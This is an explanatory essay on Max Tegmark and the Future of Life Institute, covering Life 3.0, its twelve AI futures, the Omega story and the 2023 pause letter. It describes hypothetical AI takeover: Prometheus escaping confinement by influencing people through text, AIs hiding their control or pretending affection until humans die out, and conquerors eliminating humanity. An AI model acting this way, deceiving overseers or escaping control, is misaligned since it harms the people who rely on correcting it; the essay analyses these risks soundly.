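# Max Tegmark from Life 3.0 to the campaign against building superintelligence

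## Tegmark, his institute and the terms he uses

Max Tegmark is a Swedish American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). In his widely read 2017 book, *Life 3.0*, he described twelve possible futures with advanced AI and asked readers which they wanted. In 2023 FLI asked AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks.

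### From cosmology to machine learning

Tegmark comes from Stockholm, where he took a degree in economics and then one in physics before leaving Sweden in 1990. According to MIT's *Max Tegmark*, a faculty biography, he earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, worked in Munich and Princeton, won tenure at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003 and moved to MIT in 2004. For about 25 years his main subject was precision cosmology, which combines theory with new measurements to narrow down the free parameters in models of the universe. SCAI's *Max Tegmark* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, lists more than two hundred technical papers and a part in the galaxy clustering work that shared first prize in *Science* magazine's "Breakthrough of the Year" for 2003.

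Tegmark turned his MIT group towards machine learning around 2016, six years before his podcast interview for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, according to Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he dates the group's research on AI safety from 2017. He says his interest goes back to his teens, when he thought the two biggest questions were the universe outside and the one inside our heads.

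He calls the group's aim "intelligible intelligence". A neural network learns by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its answers score well, but nobody can tell from those settings how it reaches an answer. Tegmark wants the trained network to be only the first stage. In the second, researchers would extract what the network has learned and put it into a simpler system that people can check. For one project, his team gave a computer tables of numbers from 100 famous or complicated physics equations and had it work out the formulas. He often points out that the astronomer Johannes Kepler studied planetary data for four years before he saw that planets move in ellipses, and that his team's code found this in an hour. The comparison makes the code look better than it is, since the team already knew there was a formula to find.

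Tegmark's approach to AI safety relies on proof. In a profile on the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* page, he writes that he will trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he can prove that it is, because even a superintelligence cannot do the impossible. Two years before the prohibition call, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued for going beyond ordinary guardrails, so that the laws of physics would prevent even a superintelligent adversary from causing harm. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) presented "vericoding", in which an AI writes a program along with a formal proof that the program meets its specification. The method succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but only 44% of the time in Rust and 27% in Lean. He also conjectured that people can extract a larger share of a network's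 knowledge as the network gets smarter, which might make superintelligence easier to control.

These are success rates on software tasks, and a proof covers only what the specification covers. Writing a specification for a messaging app (his team is working on Signal) is already hard, and nobody has one for "does not harm people". Still, the work suggests that Tegmark does not think safe superintelligence is impossible. He was running a research programme towards it while his institute campaigned to forbid the development of superintelligence.

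### FLI before ChatGPT

Five people founded FLI in 2014. The EA Forum's community wiki entry, *Future of Life Institute*, lists them as Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. AI was one of several concerns at the start. The launch panel, chaired by the actor Alan Alda, took place at MIT on 24 May 2014. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists speakers on synthetic biology, personal genetics and economic inequality as well as on autonomous weapons and the long-term future of AI. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the institute in its early days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us* page.

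AI became FLI's main focus in January 2015, when the institute brought AI developers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists at a conference in Puerto Rico. Tegmark told Wiblin that on 1 January 2015 he promised his wife he would stop complaining about anything unless he also put time into fixing it. One of his complaints was that nobody took AI safety seriously, and he credits the promise with both the founding of FLI and the conference. But the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* page dates the founding to May 2014 and the start of the conference to 2 January 2015, the day after he says he made the promise, so he has probably misremembered the year.

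The conference led to an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind signed it. Elon Musk said this agreement among researchers persuaded him to give $10 million. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that FLI had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million from the first part of the money. The projects ranged from systems that learn human preferences by watching behaviour to a study of how people can keep meaningful control of weapons.

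Open Philanthropy, an outside grant-maker, added $1,186,000 to that first round. Musk had capped his share at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly over three years, which made it nearly impossible to use the whole sum if any project ran for only one or two. The extra money solved this problem. Open Philanthropy praised the applicants and the review panel but criticized the compressed schedule, the patchy communication, and the advice to finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance. It suspected that this advice drove off some strong applicants and partly explained why so few of the grants went to deep learning, the method behind every large AI model since. One of the advisers who reviewed the first-round proposals for Open Philanthropy was Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and, by 2024, the main target of Tegmark's criticism.

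FLI's next large effort was a set of norms. In January 2017 it held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Before the conference, the staff drew up a list of principles from existing reports and surveyed the participants. Small groups rewrote the list on site, and a final survey measured support for each version. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) gives the 23 resulting principles, each backed by at least 90% of the participants.

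Two of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) bear directly on what Tegmark later demanded. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Under Principle 23, "Common Good", any superintelligence has to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit everyone, not just a single country or company. Under Principle 22, AI that improves or copies itself should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

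Principle 5 leaves the problem of racing to developers and gives governments no role. Principle 23 sets conditions on superintelligence and assumes that somebody may build it. In 2017 nearly everyone in the room, including people from industry, could accept both, though some had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but said that talk of superhuman AI distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. A critic from outside the process objected to the principles' vagueness in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*. The critic argued that people disagree about what a healthy society is, so a principle that protects the health of society can mean many things, and the public has to trust technology elites to pick a reasonable meaning. The objection also applies to Principle 23, since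 a developer could claim to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" while racing as fast as it liked, and the principles had no enforcement.

FLI had turned to lawmakers before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. In 2020 the institute sent the European Commission an open letter, with just over 120 signatures, asking it to plan for future capabilities and resist industry lobbying. Tegmark testified in the European Parliament on general-purpose AI in March 2022. By that summer he was gloomy. He told Wiblin that AI had arrived by the route he considered the worst case, through huge networks that anyone with enough data and computing power could train and nobody understood. He said there was a lot of money in it. He found it "hard to envision a situation where we as a species decide to stop" for long enough to make the systems safe, but less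 than nine months later FLI asked the laboratories to stop.

### The vocabulary

Tegmark's argument rests on a handful of terms, and small differences between them matter a good deal.

*The Hopium Wars* defines **artificial general intelligence (AGI)** as "AI capable of performing essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level", a definition Tegmark credits to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. *Life 3.0* had a broader definition, which the study-guide publisher SuperSummary quotes as "the ability to accomplish any goal at least as well as humans". The later definition leaves out physical tasks such as fixing a roof, and "essentially" allows for exceptions, so a system could meet it some time before meeting the one in the book. Neither definition specifies whether the human in the comparison is an average person or an expert.

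**Superintelligence** is AI far beyond human level across essentially all cognitive tasks. Tegmark argues from physics that it is possible. He told Wiblin that intelligence is information processing, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon atoms do it. The brain evolved to assemble and repair itself from common elements and run on about 25 watts. Engineers don't face these limits, so it would be odd if the brain were the best arrangement of matter for thinking. They also don't need to understand the brain first, just as people built aeroplanes about a century before they built a mechanical bird. If one accepts his claim about information processing, the rest is a strong case that machines smarter than humans can exist, though Tegmark concedes that it doesn't show when they will.

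**Intelligence explosion.** The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid series of improvements, each generation building a smarter one. This idea links AGI to superintelligence because designing AI is a cognitive task, so a system that meets the Legg definition could do it. Tegmark describes an AI that improves itself from roughly human level to "astronomically higher levels", limited only by the laws of physics. The speed would depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which the definition doesn't specify.

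**Alignment.** Tegmark calls an AI aligned if its goals match humanity's best interests and it keeps those goals as it makes itself more intelligent. The second condition is harder to meet. He complains that companies now use the word to mean only that a language model does not produce slurs or instructions for bioweapons. In his view, this trains a model not to say bad things without settling what it wants, and he compares it to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. To readers who doubt that software can want anything, he replies that a person with a heat-seeking missile behind him does not care whether it has goals in the human sense.

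**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Tegmark quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control. Tegmark sees two ways to prevent this. People could find a way to control something much smarter than themselves, possibly through formal proof, or they could align it so well that they don't need to control it.

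He distinguishes this from a second danger, in which the machines remain under human control and a few people use them to dominate everyone else. In the 2022 interview he asked Wiblin to picture his least favourite political leader in charge of the best AI, and then of the planet. A measure against one danger may do little about the other, since a dictator would want a perfectly controllable AI.

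### The documents and the question

The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- 2017: *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's book on twelve possible futures, with a survey of its readers.
- 22 March 2023: "Pause Giant AI Experiments", FLI's open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model released that month.
- October 2024: *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark's essay against an AGI race with China, with his alternative, "tool AI".
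- 22 September 2025: the date on FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute made public in October. It asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- 19 October 2025: FLI's survey of American adults on the regulation or prohibition of expert-level and superhuman AI.
- 27 February 2026: Tegmark's statement on an ultimatum from the US Department of War, in which he asks lawmakers to write limits on AI into law.

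The 2023 letter concerns any system stronger than one particular model, the 2024 essay concerns AGI, and the 2025 Statement concerns superintelligence, a higher threshold than either. The Statement's "prohibition" sounds harsher than the letter's "pause" but covers fewer systems, so the demands did not become steadily stricter.

In 2017, FLI asked developers to cooperate and attached conditions to superintelligence, but in 2025 it asked for a ban. Tegmark may have changed his mind about how near or how likely the danger was, or he may have believed much the same thing all along and given up on milder measures.

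## Life 3.0 (2017): twelve possible futures and a survey of readers

*Life 3.0* is the fullest account of what Tegmark believed before he began asking AI companies to stop. He asks readers which future they would like, and in several of the futures he describes, a superintelligence runs the world.

### Three stages of life

Tegmark sorts life by how much of itself it can redesign. He calls the body hardware and its knowledge and skills software. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, evolves both and can learn almost nothing in its lifetime. Life 2.0 evolves its hardware but designs much of its software. Humans are Life 2.0, because a person can learn French in a few years but cannot decide to grow a larger brain. Life 3.0 designs both its hardware and its software. Tegmark writes that many AI researchers expect it within the coming century, perhaps within the lifetimes of people alive today.

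The economist Robin Hanson quotes these definitions in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, his review on Overcoming Bias, but denies that the book is about them. He complains that Tegmark says little about redesigned hardware and writes mostly about software that quickly rewrites itself. The complaint is fair, since the title describes where Tegmark thinks life may end up, but his argument depends on what happens in the first hours and days of getting there.

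According to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He uses the term "universal intelligence" for a system that can acquire general intelligence given data and resources, and he puts the threshold for it at the ability to design AI. A machine that designs AI well enough can make itself good at everything else, so it may be close to superintelligence while still worse than people at most things.

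In the same notes, AGI covers only cognitive tasks, as it does in Tegmark's 2024 essay. The book's definition was therefore not consistently broader than the essay's, although the "any goal" wording that SuperSummary quotes might suggest it was.

### The Omega team

Tegmark (2017) opens with a story about a machine that crosses this threshold. The Omegas are a research team inside a large technology company, and their colleagues think they are decades from success. The chief executive picked them for brilliance, ambition and idealism. They know their plan is dangerous, but they go ahead because they fear that less idealistic people will otherwise get there first, much as physicists who joined the Manhattan Project did.

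They believe in Good's intelligence explosion, so they make their AI, Prometheus, extremely good at one task, programming AI systems. They launch it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. Prometheus starts out slightly worse than its makers but works so fast that it does thousands of person-years of work almost at once. By 10 a.m. it has completed its first redesign of itself. The fifth version, at 2 p.m., beats all the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the tenth is ready to earn money.

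It starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs such as transcribing audio. The Omegas earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on Amazon's computers. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles every eight hours. The team stops at about $1 million a day because larger sums would attract attention.

A security specialist talks the Omegas out of selling computer games next, although they calculate that a game could turn $1 million into $250 million within about a week. A game needs full access to the customer's computer, and nobody on the team can tell what Prometheus might have hidden in the code. The team keeps the main system off the internet. Its smaller programs run inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. For the transcription jobs, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. After each job the team's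 software wipes the box and reinstalls the program, so the program cannot learn from one job to the next.

Films and text carry less risk than software, so the Omegas start a media company. Its animated series bring in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. The team hides behind shell companies and fake film studios in towns that few journalists will visit. Prometheus also writes research reports, which the Omegas pass to engineers who believe colleagues at another site wrote them. Within two years those engineers have built better computer hardware than any before it, and the Omegas use it only to upgrade Prometheus.

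The Omegas then turn to politics. They run free news channels at a loss until viewers trust them, then use the channels to persuade. They back democracy, free trade, open borders, and cuts to taxes, armies and social services, with the real aim of weakening every existing centre of power. Their companies supply the services that governments no longer pay for. This costs them little, because the poorest half of humanity had been earning only about 4% of the world's income. A charitable alliance slowly takes over the work of governments, and by the end a single power runs the planet. In polls, most people say their lives are improving.

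Tegmark does not reveal what the Omegas plan to do next. He ends the story, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), by asking readers whether anything like it could happen and whether they would want it to. The second question is hard because wars have mostly stopped and schools have improved, but nobody outside the team knew enough to agree to any of it. So far the machine has done what it was built for, and the danger comes from the few people who own it.

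Prometheus might not keep obeying the Omegas. In chapter 4, Tegmark returns to the story under the headings "Totalitarianism" and "Prometheus Takes Over the World". The prelude already contains one way Prometheus could take over. The Omegas take great care that no code escapes, but they build data centres from Prometheus's blueprints and follow its advice on which politicians to promote and whom to bribe, so it can influence the outside world through text alone.

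### The twelve scenarios

Chapter 5 covers the next 10,000 years and describes twelve possible outcomes of building advanced AI or failing to build it. FLI published a short guide to them, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). The table sorts the outcomes by whether a superintelligence exists and who is in control.

| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Who is in control | Do humans survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
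| Libertarian utopia | Yes | No single party | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | The AI, openly | Yes |
| Protector god | Yes | The AI, in hiding | Yes |
| Zookeeper | Yes | The AI | Some |
| Conquerors | Yes | The AI | No |
| Descendants | Yes | The AI | No |
| Enslaved god | Yes | The people who confine it | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | People, within a limit that the AI enforces | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | People, including cyborgs and uploads | Yes |
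| 1984 | No | A surveillance state | Yes |
| Reversion | No | People, without modern technology | Yes |
| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | No |

Conn mentions the absence of superintelligence only for the last three futures. Chapter notes from Innovation Vista group the egalitarian utopia with them because nobody in it has an incentive to build a superintelligence. Conn's wording fits this reading, since it includes superintelligences among the inhabitants of the libertarian utopia but not the egalitarian one.

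The two utopias differ over property. In the libertarian version, humans, cyborgs, uploads (minds copied into computers) and superintelligences live side by side because they all respect property rights. In the egalitarian version, people have abolished property and everyone receives a guaranteed income, so an inventor could not get rich from a superintelligence. The libertarian version is harder to believe. Tegmark asks why a balance of power among several superintelligences should last for millennia, when they could merge or the smartest could take over. Humans would keep their land only as long as their much stronger neighbours chose to respect their property rights.

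An AI rules in five of the scenarios. Everybody knows that the benevolent dictator runs society, and most people approve of its strict rules. The protector god intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in charge of their own lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The zookeeper keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Innovation Vista nevertheless classes the zookeeper with the friendly AIs.

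In the other two, humans die out. The conquerors decide that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and get rid of them by a method people don't understand. The descendants give humanity a graceful exit, and the last humans see them as parents see a gifted child. Tegmark finds the two cases "remarkably similar" because they differ only in how the AIs treat the last human generations. He asks how anyone could be sure that the affectionate robot children weren't only pretending until humans had died out.

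Hanson makes fun of this by writing that his own children have never proved to him that they aren't pretending either. The joke only works if AIs are like children in the relevant way. But children get most of their drives from the same evolutionary history as their parents, and Tegmark argues that nobody knows how to give a machine a comparable inheritance.

People keep the upper hand in two scenarios that include a superintelligence. In the enslaved god scenario, a confined superintelligence produces technology and wealth, which its owners can use well or badly. The Omegas are in this scenario as long as Prometheus stays confined. In the gatekeeper scenario, the superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating a second one. People have plenty of robots slightly less intelligent than humans, but their technology never advances beyond a certain point.

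Other writers still use Tegmark's names for the scenarios. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) sorts the possible outcomes of artificial superintelligence (ASI) by his scenarios and rates the protector god "very good" for humanity and the benevolent dictator "good". The ranking is disputable, because the protector god deceives people about who is in charge and the dictator does not. The paper also lists both utopias in one row as outcomes of superintelligence, although the egalitarian utopia has no superintelligence.

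### What it costs to prevent superintelligence

Conn describes 1984 as a world where progress is "permanently curtailed not by an AI but by a human-led Orwellian surveillance state" that bans certain kinds of AI research. In Reversion, people give up modern technology and live in the style of the Amish. In Self-destruction, humanity kills itself, for example through nuclear war or engineered disease, before anyone builds a superintelligence.

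The book offered few options to readers in 2017 who only wanted AI to stay below that level. The gatekeeper scenario would keep it there, but someone would have to build a superintelligence first. The egalitarian utopia requires the whole world to lose interest in getting richer. None of the twelve futures has governments agreeing to ban one technology and otherwise carrying on as before, so the book has no counterpart to the 2025 Statement and its conditions for lifting the prohibition.

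The Omega story helps to explain why a ban looks so grim in the book. The Omegas hide their work from their own company, and when outsiders start to speculate that the new media business has strong AI, they keep the secret with a fairly successful disinformation campaign. To catch a team like that, a government would have to watch nearly everyone who owned a computer cluster. A ban would be easier to enforce if building superintelligence needed enormous data centres and thousands of staff, because inspectors could find the buildings. How much freedom people must give up to prevent superintelligence therefore depends partly on how small and secret a successful team could be.

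In the book, Tegmark takes pride in an open letter against autonomous weapons, signed by over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people. Hanson answers that countries have rarely banned a military technology. He thinks a ban makes sense only when the technology is unusually harmful and the ban is unusually easy to enforce, and he doubts that military robots qualify. Superintelligence, as Tegmark describes it, is easily harmful enough, but under the assumptions of the Omega story a ban on it would be too hard to enforce.

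### The survey

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reports on the first 14,866 people to answer a public FLI questionnaire that accompanied the book. The questions cover when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that would be a good thing. They also cover who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious, what a civilization should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. At the end, respondents pick their ideal society from the twelve scenarios.

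The survey question most important to Tegmark's later campaign is whether people want superintelligence at all. Eight years before the Statement, FLI was already treating "no" as a reasonable answer, although the wording leans slightly toward "yes". Before the question, respondents read that everything we love about civilization is arguably the product of intelligence, and that machines might help us do even better. A sentence about the worry that such machines could end up controlling us follows.

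FLI published the results online as charts and promised to update them as more people took part, so any percentage taken from them describes the respondents up to a particular day. The percentages don't represent the public, because the respondents were volunteers who found the survey after reading the book, hearing Tegmark speak or following FLI. People who had never thought about superintelligence, or who found the subject silly, were unlikely to take part. A random sample of 14,866 people would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure doesn't apply to volunteers, because adding more people of the same kind doesn't make the group more representative.

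Pollsters can measure public opinion better with far fewer people if they choose them to match the population. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the polling firm YouGov for a nationally representative survey on AI, and still urged caution in reading the results. FLI moved in this direction with *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports a national survey of 2,000 American adults. The two FLI surveys asked different groups different questions, so they cannot show a trend in opinion. The first is better understood as an invitation to join a conversation, which is how FLI presented it.

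### "What do you want?"

Tegmark ends chapter 4 with a section called "What Will Actually Happen?" and chapter 5 with one called "What Do You Want?". His answer to the first question is that nobody knows. Some people have told him they are sure that one thing or another won't happen, but he thinks it "wise to be humble at this stage". On the survey page he objects to asking what will happen, because people who ask this passively treat the future as already settled. He says they should decide what they want and then try to bring it about.

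He took the same position in interviews that year. In the Future of Life Institute's edited podcast *Life 3.0* (2017), the interviewer asked which of the twelve scenarios he hoped for and which scared him. He didn't pick one, but said he had enjoyed inventing them because people obsess about gloomy futures and need positive ones to aim at. He found arguing over whether to worry "really boring" compared with asking what people could do now to improve the odds. He also asked whose goals a powerful AI should serve, naming Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and ISIS as possibilities, and did not want to leave the choice to "tech nerds like myself".

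Most of what he said sounded hopeful. In Massive Science's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he credited technology with everything that made 2017 better than the Stone Age, but added that AI was "not going to be fine by default". He told BBC Science Focus that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that he was an optimist. Science Friday's *What Would an A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like in 10,000 Years* introduced him as someone who thinks people must picture the future they want before they can steer AI towards it.

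The *Guardian* ran its 2017 interview under a headline to the effect that machines taking control need not be a bad thing, which is a reasonable summary of part of the book. Machines are in control in five of the scenarios. People live well in two of them, the benevolent dictator and the protector god, but are dead or in a zoo in the other three. Tegmark attaches no probabilities to any of the five, so the book supports the claim that machine control could turn out well, but not that it probably would.

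In the interview, Tegmark also gives his main warning, that the real worry about advanced AI is its competence. He calls the fear of conscious, evil machines a red herring. The Otago Daily Times reprint has "incompetence", but the sentence after it there makes clear that this is a misprint. A superintelligence would be very good at reaching its goals, he argues, so people need to be sure that those goals match theirs. He compares it to a person who builds a hydroelectric plant in an area full of anthills and drowns the ants despite having nothing against them.

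The interviewer called the book "very far from a jeremiad against AI" and thought it closer to a celebration of what superintelligence could do. Impett's *New Left Review* review, *Prometheus Wired*, mentions it just after complaining about "hardly less alarmist" books that keep AI in fashion. Both reactions are understandable, since Tegmark praises the future that superintelligence could bring but worries about the process of getting there.

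One weakness of Tegmark's questions to readers is that they make all twelve futures look available to choose, but nobody can choose the protector god without knowing how to build a machine whose goal is to protect people. Tegmark acknowledges this in a later chapter, which Hanson quotes, where he writes that a self-improving AI might not keep the goals its makers gave it, just as people often drop their childhood goals. He says we don't yet know how to build one that is certain to stay friendly, "or even whether it's possible". He also says that the problems of giving AI our goals and deciding whose goals to use both "need to be solved before any superintelligence is developed".

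That last phrase sets a condition much like the ones FLI adopted in 2025, though it dates from 2017, when Tegmark was supposedly hopeful. He presents it as his opinion about the right order of work, with no one to enforce it, and he doesn't say what should happen if a company ignores it.

### Two objections to the Omega story

Hanson's main objection on Overcoming Bias is that the Omegas could not exist. In the history of technology, progress has usually come in small steps and the leading team has usually been only a little ahead. For Prometheus to work, a single team would have to discover a simple method that makes a computer better at thinking in general, before it gets better at anything in particular, and keep that method secret. Hanson says people don't learn like that. Students mostly pick up specific skills, and they struggle to apply a lecture to a slightly different exam question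 a month later. The nearest precedent he can think of is when humans first learned to talk, reason and copy one another, and even then they needed roughly a million years to take over the planet.

He overstates one detail when he writes that Prometheus gets by without vast amounts of hardware. Tegmark gives it a custom-built cluster in long rows of racks and a local copy of much of the web. The larger point still holds, since no real team has built an AI that went from slightly worse than its programmers to far better in an afternoon.

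Tegmark has several answers in the book. He admits a "major controversy" over a fast takeoff, a jump from below human level to far above it in "days, not decades", and over whether it would leave a single power in control. He gives the rest of the chapter to slower takeoffs and to worlds with many competing powers. As for the undiscovered method, he suspects there are simpler ways to make a thinking machine than the one evolution found. He also thinks trial and error will stop working. People invented fire, made mistakes with it, and then invented the fire extinguisher. That was acceptable because no single fire could destroy everything, but he argues that at some point a technology becomes so powerful that one accident outweighs all its benefits. This is why society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on the safety of mousetraps.

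Hanson calls nuclear power a particularly bad example because, in his view, too much precaution has more or less killed it. He is also unpersuaded by Tegmark's suspicions about simple designs, and his argument here is stronger. A suspicion that something is easy to find is weak evidence that one team will find it first and keep it to itself. "Days, not decades" also leaves out the timescales in between. A takeoff that lasted two or three years would give rivals time to catch up but leave lawmakers very little time to act.

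The dispute weakens the case for alarm less than Hanson suggests. An AI whose goals drift as it improves is dangerous whether one company has it or ten do, and whether the improvement takes a weekend or a decade. If Hanson is right, there will be more warning and more chances to correct mistakes. That is a serious reason to worry less, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to keep an AI's goals from drifting. Events since then have partly supported each man. Large language models learn broadly first and then pick up particular tasks with little extra training, which is closer to Prometheus than Hanson expected. But they needed huge amounts of data and computing power, and several companies reached similar results at about the same time.

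The other objection rests on this last fact. The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin argues that the Prometheus story is wrong about how AI would spread. The Omegas keep their AI secret and sell only its products, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and competitors soon followed. A technology that millions of people use can't give one hidden team the power to outwit every newspaper, bank and government, because those institutions have it too.

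Tegmark never presented the story as a forecast, and in 2022 he told Wiblin it was bad news that others could train such systems so easily. Whether the spread of AI is reassuring depends on what has spread. Access to a chatbot gives many people useful tools, but it doesn't give them control over the most capable system in a company's laboratory, which the company may use for months before it sells anything. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark thought a world with several owners of superintelligence "might prove rather unstable and short-lived", because whichever owner seemed to have the strongest AI would be tempted to strike first.

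## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

*Life 3.0* set a condition for building superintelligence but didn't say who should enforce it. FLI was more specific in an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter told companies what to stop and asked governments to act if the companies refused.

### What FLI asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), mainly calls on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4, and it wrote that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general". Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such systems. Journalists sometimes missed this distinction, and TIME had to correct a September 2023 article that claimed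 FLI wanted to pause all development.

FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It did not say which governments, or under what law.

The letter also did not explain how anyone would check compliance. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI work at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered in its FAQ that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This is workable because computation takes chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. But OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 needed, so outsiders could only estimate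 where to set the threshold.

Albergotti (2023) interviewed Tegmark for the news site Semafor six months after the letter, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, and asked him about limits on computing power. Tegmark compared them to limits on plutonium and enriched uranium. He said that few companies make the chips and that the largest clusters use megawatts of power, so "you can detect it from space." He wanted chip makers to know who their big buyers were. Later in the interview he said that the trend towards smaller, more efficient models made everything scarier, since the brain does difficult thinking on very little power. Both points are plausible, but together they mean that a fixed limit on computation would work for some years and then let through increasingly dangerous systems, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

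FLI wanted companies and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and to focus their research on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, mark synthetic media so that people could recognise it, make companies liable for harm, and pay for safety research. FLI also asked for institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy, that it expected from AI.

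No government could do all this in half a year, and FLI admitted in the FAQ that it would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". FLI also set a very high standard for the protocols, requiring that systems that followed them be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent. Under those principles, AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker test that a car can pass without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

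Six months was only the minimum pause that the letter asked for. FLI also wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and it set no date for that. A company that took this sentence literally might have to wait many years. The 2025 Statement is closer to this sentence than to the six months in the headline, because it makes a prohibition depend on conditions rather than a date.

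FLI justified the timing by quoting OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

### The signatories

FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting a few outsiders, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Everyone else saw the text only when FLI asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The letter had 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September, so nearly all of them signed in the first six weeks.

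Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. The physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel Prizes the following year, also signed. So did three research scientists at DeepMind, including FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna. The heads of two AI firms, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, were on the list, but FLI's list of prominent signatories does not include the chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. FLI had won over DeepMind's founders in 2015 with a letter that asked for research, but a letter that asked companies to stop work was harder to sign.

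FLI had trouble checking the signatures. Someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and people added false names before FLI was ready. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, which relied on reporting by Vice, these included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. FLI then began to verify new signatories. It promised in the FAQ that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but not that all 30,000 were. The false entries embarrassed FLI but didn't affect the argument for a pause.

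Musk's name was a bigger distraction. His foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor, and he had co-founded OpenAI before leaving it on bad terms in 2018. There were thus some grounds to suspect that a rival wanted to slow OpenAI down, but little reason to suspect the same of Bengio, Russell or the others, who had no such quarrel.

### Why companies that want to slow down keep going

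Tegmark explained his reasoning in April 2023 in a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Video Highlight's *The Case for Halting AI Development*, a summary of the conversation, he began by saying that since 2014 AI had advanced faster than he expected, while technical safety work and policymaking had gone slower than he expected. GPT-4 impressed him because it could reason remarkably well despite its simple design. Information passes through the network in one direction, with no loops for revisiting a thought. He concluded that human-like intelligence is easier to build than he had assumed, and that small fixes could bring large improvements.

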